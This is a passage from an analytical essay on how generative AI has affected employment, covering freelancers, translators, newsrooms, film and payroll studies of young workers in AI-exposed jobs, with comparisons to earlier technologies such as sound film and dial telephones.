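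Blocking AI companies has the same weakness as the newspapers' restrictions on radio news in 1933, because an AI company can still summarise the publishers that do not block it. The newspapers' circulation kept rising, but the publishers that blocked AI appear to have lost visits as a result.

The effect of AI summaries on publishers most resembles that of Craigslist, or of the free news sites that took readers from Norwegian tabloids. But Craigslist needed nothing from newspapers, while Google's summaries depend on other people's articles. If enough publishers closed or withheld their work, the summaries would get worse, so Google has some reason to pay publishers. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get better terms than small ones in any such deals.

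### Freelance writing and illustration

Online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr are a good place to look for early effects of automation, because clients hire freelancers for small jobs and can stop at any time. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared Upwork freelancers in writing and related work with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. In the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first group got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Highly rated freelancers fared no better. After image generators such as Midjourney appeared, the earnings of designers and illustrators fell by about 9 per cent.

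Job advertisements fell further. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that posts for writing and coding on a large marketplace fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work, and posts for image creation by 17 per cent. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) estimated that demand for the most replaceable skills, including some kinds of writing and translation, was 20 to 50 per cent below its expected level, with the largest falls in short jobs. The estimates differ partly because freelancers who lose some clients can find others, and partly because each study defines work exposed to AI differently.

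All three studies use data that end in 2023, so they measure the effect of the first ChatGPT and the image generators of that time. More recently, Stevens (2026), an economist at the payments firm Ramp, tracked American firms' spending on freelance marketplaces and AI companies until the third quarter of 2025. Firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their marketplace spending most and adopted AI fastest. For each dollar they stopped spending on marketplaces, they spent about three cents more on AI.

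That is a much larger saving than cinemas made by replacing their orchestras. But firms that happened to be hiring many freelancers in 2022 would probably have hired fewer later anyway, and the payments do not show what kind of work the freelancers did. The change appears milder in Fiverr's accounts. Fiverr had about 4.3 million active buyers at the end of 2022 and 3.3 million in September 2025, but average annual spending per buyer rose from about $262 to $330. Multiplying the two gives a fall in total spending of about 3 per cent before inflation. Clients may be using AI for small jobs and still paying people for larger ones, though the end of the pandemic boom in online work could also explain the loss of buyers.

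Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace before and after it admitted AI-made images. The number of images on sale rose and customers bought more, but fewer artists who did not use AI kept selling there. Demand grew, as it did for sound films, but this did not protect the artists who had supplied the market before. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for the professions as a whole.

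Illustrators most resemble the musicians whose records replaced them on the radio, since image generators learned from illustrators' pictures. Petrillo's union could stop making new records until the companies agreed to pay, but illustrators mostly work alone, and AI companies had already collected their past work when the dispute began. The losses on freelance marketplaces were more gradual than those in cinemas, where one machine did the pit orchestra's whole job. Clients who use an image generator still have to choose among its pictures and get the details right, and some would rather pay someone to do that.

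### Translators

Machine translation is older than ChatGPT, so its effect on translators has had longer to show. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examines what happened after Google released its Translate app in 2010. The underlying paper compares 695 local labour markets in the United States by how much people there used Google Translate. Translator employment did worse where use was higher, and an instrumental variable analysis gave the same result. Demand for foreign language skills in other jobs also fell.

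AI has led to about 28,000 fewer translation jobs, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). That is a large number for an occupation with fewer than 100,000 workers in American statistics. Employers never created most of these jobs, as the number of translators was still rising, but more slowly. This mainly hurt people who might have become translators, whereas dial telephones hurt older operators most.

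Pay is a better sign of what happened to people already in the profession. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that around 2010, growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped and their pay began to fall relative to the average. The number of translators has fallen since newer AI tools arrived.

Translators who remain often correct a machine's draft instead of writing their own, and their expertise has lost value as that of Autor's taxi drivers did. Telephone operators had no such intermediate stage. Translation suggests that a tool can hold down an occupation's pay and recruitment for more than a decade before the number of workers falls. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so other occupations whose numbers have held steady since 2022 could still be at that earlier stage.

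The evidence on translators doesn't isolate the effect of generative AI. The study of local markets measures the effect of the 2010 app, which used an older and much weaker kind of machine translation. The fall in the number of translators since then is a national trend, which could also reflect tighter budgets or changes in how statisticians classify the work.

### Newsrooms

Newspapers were losing jobs long before AI. To estimate AI's part, Zhao and Berman counted job advertisements from 30 newspaper publishers. Editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of new advertisements after ChatGPT's release, with no sudden drop. This is evidence against rapid automation of reporting, but the share can rise while the total number of advertisements falls. Zhao and Berman also concentrate on the period before May 2024, because traffic from search fell only after that.

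In late 2026 some employers linked job cuts to lost search traffic. Business Insider said on 2 December that it would cut about a quarter of its staff, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*, attributes to AI answers reducing its search traffic. It was the site's third round of layoffs in a year (Katz, 2026, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*). In his first message to staff, reprinted in Roush (2026), *Business Insider layoffs*, the chief executive did not give this reason and spoke only of becoming "a smaller company". He had taken over in June, and new chief executives often reorganise. Future, the owner of Tom's Guide, also made redundancies in October after losing readers to AI Overviews.

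The Business Insider cuts are similar to those in Norway, where newspapers cut office, printing and delivery staff more than journalists. Business Insider says its newsroom is losing a smaller share of jobs than other departments, according to *Business Insider Cuts a Quarter of Its Staff* (Faisal, 2026). It also plans newsletters and events built around well-known journalists. The company is looking for a new use for the old medium, as Riepl would have expected. But Business Insider, which is owned by Döpfner's company, Axel Springer, has always been a website, so the old medium is now an internet publisher.

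The Telegraph, a British newspaper, gave a different reason for cutting up to 100 jobs in October. It wants to become a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker, 2026, *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*). That suggests the automation channel, though wanting to use AI does not show that AI can already do the work of the people who are leaving.

Other cuts in 2026 had causes that were clearly different or at least mixed:

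- BuzzFeed laid off about 180 people, a third of its staff, in July. Dina (2026), in *BuzzFeed cuts a third of its staff, and AI didn’t save it*, describes a long decline and a new owner's first big cut. The company had bet on AI to reverse the decline.
- Reach, a large British newspaper group, proposed 160 more editorial cuts and the closure of three local websites in September, as it made the time readers spend on its pages its main measure of success, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*.
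- Sherwood News lost staff when its parent, a financial technology company, cut a tenth of its own workforce, as Tobitt (2026), in *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*, records.

The Guardian, by contrast, planned about 55 new jobs in Britain, the United States and Australia, according to *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push* (Tobitt, 2026). Announcements like these cannot show AI's total effect on jobs, because employers may blame it for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it, and hiring plans get less attention than layoffs. In them, lost search traffic is so far a more common explanation for newsroom cuts than machines writing the news.

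Automation has added stories that newspapers would probably not have paid people to write. RADAR, a British service that predates generative AI, let five journalists file more than 400,000 local stories in three years, according to Hermida in *Divergent paths for journalism's future with AI*. Each journalist could file about 27,000 stories a year because software filled in the local figures for each area. No publisher had employed thousands of reporters to write those stories by hand. Newer models can write articles that publishers do pay for, so RADAR is weak evidence of what happens when AI replaces existing work.

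### Film

The film industry in Los Angeles County shrank from about 142,000 jobs at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later, before AI could make usable footage. Writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, and streaming companies cut their spending after years of rapid growth. OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public only in December 2024. Filming on location in the area fell by about another 16 per cent in 2025, but much production had moved to places with larger tax credits, and the number of filming days does not show how much of the fall was due to that and how much to AI.

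Ferguson argues that AI is already upending filmmaking. The employment totals are too broad to test this claim. AI's effects would probably appear first in visual effects, storyboards and dubbing, where it does tasks that studios used to pay for separately, and those workers are a small part of the total.

Sound film is the obvious precedent for AI in Hollywood, and contracts have mattered in both cases. Most of Washington's cinema musicians kept their jobs until their contract changed. The agreements that ended the 2023 strikes stopped studios from treating AI as a writer and required them to get an actor's consent before using a digital copy of that actor. Studios still need writers and actors for most productions, so the writers' and actors' unions have the kind of bargaining power that projectionists had and musicians lacked. But the agreements bind only the studios that signed them.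 If audiences moved to AI videos made outside Hollywood, union members could lose work without any studio breaking its agreement.

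## AI's effects so far on employment as a whole

On a reassuring reading of media history, AI should leave total employment roughly stable while people change occupations, as young women moved into typing and restaurant work after dial telephones replaced local operators. On a pessimistic reading, job losses should start among the workers who are easiest to replace, then spread to older workers and to occupations that AI barely affected at first, and pay should fall too.

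Both readings predict early losses in some exposed occupations, so such losses don't show which reading is right. Data on workers' ages, occupations and earnings, and on who joins and leaves each firm, are more useful. Researchers can use them to see whether young people shut out of exposed occupations find other work, and whether a gap that opens among the young later reaches the middle-aged. The monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate includes too few people in each age group and occupation to show this clearly, but payroll records cover millions of workers.

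### American payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records to follow one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how well language models could do each occupation's tasks.

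Employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent across all ages between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. The study therefore finds no evidence of widespread displacement, and the result for exposed occupations as a whole is inconclusive by the 10 per cent rule.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left it about 19 per cent lower in the exposed jobs than if it had grown there at the same rate as in the others. The same calculation gave a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025.

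Growth in other jobs made up for part of this loss. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups, so an 11 per cent fall removed about six jobs. The other 43 were in less exposed jobs, which grew by 10 per cent, adding about four. Employment in this age group fell by about 2 per cent overall, while it grew in every older group, by as much as 11 per cent for people aged 35 to 40. The records do not show whether the young people missing from exposed jobs took the extra jobs elsewhere.

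If losses were spreading, they should appear next among slightly older workers. The table shows how employment changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The last column adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree.

| Age | Difference, no adjustment | Difference, adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
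| 22–25 | −18 points | −9 points |
| 26–30 | −5 points | −5 points |
| 31–34 | −1 point | −2 points |
| 35–40 | 0 | +1 point |
| 41–49 | +3 points | 0 |
| 50 and over | −1 point | −3 points |

Only the figures for the youngest workers are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted one only barely. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021, there was a statistically significant unadjusted gap of 7 points for people aged 26 to 30. There is therefore a slight sign of losses among people in their late twenties, but no sign of losses among those over 35.

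Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. There is no sign that they pushed out more of the young workers they already had. Fewer people have been leaving their jobs since 2022, and among young workers the rate of leaving fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. The loss therefore mainly affected people who had not yet entered these jobs, as it did in translation after 2010.

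How people use AI seems to matter for employment. Anthropic publishes data on which occupational tasks people bring to its Claude models, and on whether they hand those tasks over or work on them with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 per cent lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards handing tasks over. The difference was about 4 per cent for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Employment of workers in their forties was about 2 per cent higher for each standard deviation by which use leaned towards working with the model. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

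Pay has hardly responded to AI so far, and starting salaries for young workers show no clear relationship with exposure to it. But the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, and employers usually adjust hiring before salaries, so stable pay is only weak evidence against the pessimistic reading.

The 19 per cent figure could overstate AI's effect, partly because graduates fill most of the highly exposed jobs. Adjusting for education halves the gap in the main sample and reduces it to 6 points in the second, a gap that could be due to chance. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Or it may correctly remove the effect of a separate problem in the graduate job market, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic.

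The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, which is national. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the survey, with a margin of error from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but disagree on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates in 2024, which makes comparisons of totals unreliable. A national gap of 19 per cent is therefore doubtful, but there is good evidence for a large gap in office industries.

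### Europe and Canada

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). Fewer contracts have also been ending. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Headcount can stay level even when there are fewer openings. A firm of 100 people that used to hire ten and lose ten each year might now hire seven and lose seven. It still employs 100 people, but it has 30 per cent fewer openings. Judging AI's effect by headcount would therefore miss the people trying to get hired, who are losing most according to the American records.

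French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms carried out between February and April 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). About two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions such as administration, and 31 per cent of the users had already seen productivity gains. Over the same three years, firms expected larger productivity gains but no significant fall in their selling prices. Managers' forecasts are often wrong, but if prices do not fall, demand has little room to grow in the way that once protected cotton workers' jobs.

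Firms that adopt AI have mostly been growing. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as computer security, and fell with others, such as administrative work. The European Central Bank surveyed about 5,300 euro-area firms and found that those using or investing in AI were not yet replacing staff, and that those planning to invest in it also planned to hire more. Both results are reassuring about the adopters but provide little information about their competitors. If one publisher gains readers by using AI, for example, jobs may disappear at the publisher that lost those readers.

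Insee (2026), the French statistical office, reports that employment in both France and the United States has begun to fall in the industries most exposed to AI, particularly computer programming, while the value they produce keeps rising. The decline mainly affects young entrants. A simple slump would have reduced output as well. The growth in American developers that Bessen reported is compatible with this decline, because many developers work outside the programming industry.

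In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used data on individual workers and their workplaces and found almost exactly zero effect on earnings and hours. Young Danes in exposed jobs had also lost ground, but not because their employers had adopted AI.

Canadian data give the strongest reason to doubt that AI explains young workers' trouble in general. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Earlier in the year, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew from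 November 2022 to December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. If AI were the cause, growth should have been weaker for graduates, since they do more of the work AI can do.

Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 was greatest among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Few teenagers have the office jobs that language models affect, and Royer and Tapp attribute the weakness partly to a slowing economy. The Bank of Canada did find a difference by exposure to AI, though over a period that began three years before ChatGPT. Since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding jobs in highly exposed occupations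 than in others, while workers in both have left or lost jobs at about the same rate.

Where these studies find a change linked to exposure to AI, it is mostly a fall in hiring. An Irish government report described by Gizmodo reached the same conclusion. The studies disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

### Job postings that fell before ChatGPT

The main objection to the American findings is that hiring in exposed occupations turned down too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dated the downturn using 238 million online job advertisements. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that exposed jobs had begun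 to deteriorate before ChatGPT.

Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and firms could hardly have replaced staff with AI that quickly. OpenAI first let other companies build its chat model into their own software in March 2023, and it did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for businesses until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

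Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates for the fall in job advertisements. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, at the fastest pace in forty years, just as advertisements peaked. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38 per cent of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in these industries, compared with less than 2 per cent of workers in the least exposed.

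They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to hit the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 22-to-25 group loses its 25-year-olds, who turn 26, and gains no 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by 25 per cent, from 400 to 300. The 26-to-30 group loses 100 people and gains 100, so it stays the same size. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs did fall roughly in parallel.

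This example shows that the losses among young workers may come from a hiring freeze that applied to everyone, but not what caused the freeze. A freeze caused by AI would produce the same result as one caused by interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, for whom hiring works much the same way in exposed and unexposed jobs.

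Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to the point about interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, published in February 2026. Using another team's estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged. The estimates date from before 2020 and mainly capture the effect on industries that produce goods, so they may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work.

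In the same reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the objection about timing, accepting that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier losses. When they compared exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm, which cancels out any shock to the whole firm, the relative decline among young workers became significant only in 2024. A start in 2024 is also more plausible for AI, because by then firms had had time to buy business versions of the tools and reorganise around them. However, these within-firm estimates are less reliable than they looked in February, because the researchers found in their August revision that the estimates were sensitive to how they processed the data.

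The pandemic complicates both accounts. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall had returned relative employment to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. It then kept falling for more than three years, including after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall, and a return to normal after the pandemic would not explain that further decline.

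Iscenko and Curto Millet are therefore probably right about 2022 and much of 2023. Their account explains the following years less well, since their data end in August 2025 and the gap was wider a year later. Remote work remains a possible alternative explanation. In a study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and early-career hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found the link, so the results seem to differ because the data do.

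### What these studies can miss

Nearly all this research compares occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. Like rollout studies of television, it cannot detect an effect that both groups share. It would miss, for example, firms stopping hiring in every department to pay for AI, or AI making the whole economy richer and raising demand for all kinds of work.

The comparison can also count the same loss twice. If all the growth in young people's employment in less exposed jobs came from people who would otherwise have had exposed ones, the 19 per cent gap includes them both as missing from exposed jobs and as extra workers elsewhere, and the true loss in exposed jobs is 11 per cent. If the less exposed jobs would have grown anyway, the 19 per cent figure needs no correction.

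The exposure ratings are based on what language models could do in the GPT-4 era. As newer models operate office software on their own, some occupations in the comparison group also become exposed, so the measured gap between the groups understates AI's effect.

New kinds of jobs are hard to find in any of these data. The American study matches each job title to a 2010 list of occupations, so a new one counts as whichever old occupation it most resembles. Its main sample includes only firms that existed in January 2021 and survived until June 2026. It therefore leaves out start-ups founded in 2024 and publishers that closed after losing their readers, although the competition channel does the most damage through closures. Including firms that opened or closed gave similar results, but ADP has few very small clients. Freelancers, who were among the first to lose work to AI, are not on a payroll.

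Slow adoption could mean that some effects are still to come. In the third quarter of 2025 only 12 per cent of large American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The French figure of two-thirds is higher partly because it counts any use, including experiments. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, concluded in June 2026 that nobody could yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms were using it only modestly. It added that some firms had blamed AI for redundancies they were making for other reasons.

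### How long job losses took before

ChatGPT appeared four years ago. The table sets that period beside earlier cases in which researchers or statisticians counted jobs.

| Workers | Technology and start date | Jobs in the early years | Jobs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cinema musicians | Recorded film scores, 1926 | −50% between 1928–29 and 1930–31 | Few remained |
| American telephone operators | Dial telephones, 1919 | +35% from 1920 to 1930 | −5% from 1930 to 1940, about 5,000 left by 2019 |
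| American bank tellers | Cash machines, around 1970 | Rising | Down more than 40% from 2010 to 2025 |
| American newspaper staff | The web, mid-1990s | −6% over the whole of the 1990s | −42% from 2000 to 2010 |
| American translators | Google Translate app, 2010 | Rising slowly | Falling since newer AI tools arrived |
| Americans aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | ChatGPT, 2022 | −11% by June 2026 | Unknown |

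Only the cinema musicians had lost a large share of their jobs within about four years. In the other historical cases, the national total was still growing or had barely fallen by then, so the technology would have seemed harmless. Stable total employment in 2026 is what we would expect if AI were harmless to jobs, but employment in most of these occupations also held up before it declined.

Employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen faster than it did among bank tellers or newspaper staff. The comparison is uneven, though, because the young workers are one age group in one sample of firms, and a narrow group can shrink quickly while its occupation does not. Similarly, losses among telephone operators were much larger in the towns that had changed to dial than in the national count.

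Job losses came fastest in cinemas, where the equipment did the musicians' whole task from the first day. Firms can buy access to AI in minutes, but most office jobs include work that the early models could not do.

AI has also improved a lot in those four years. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the French survey in April, so neither covers the models that Epoch AI tested in November. Most of the employment evidence is about systems weaker than those firms can now buy.
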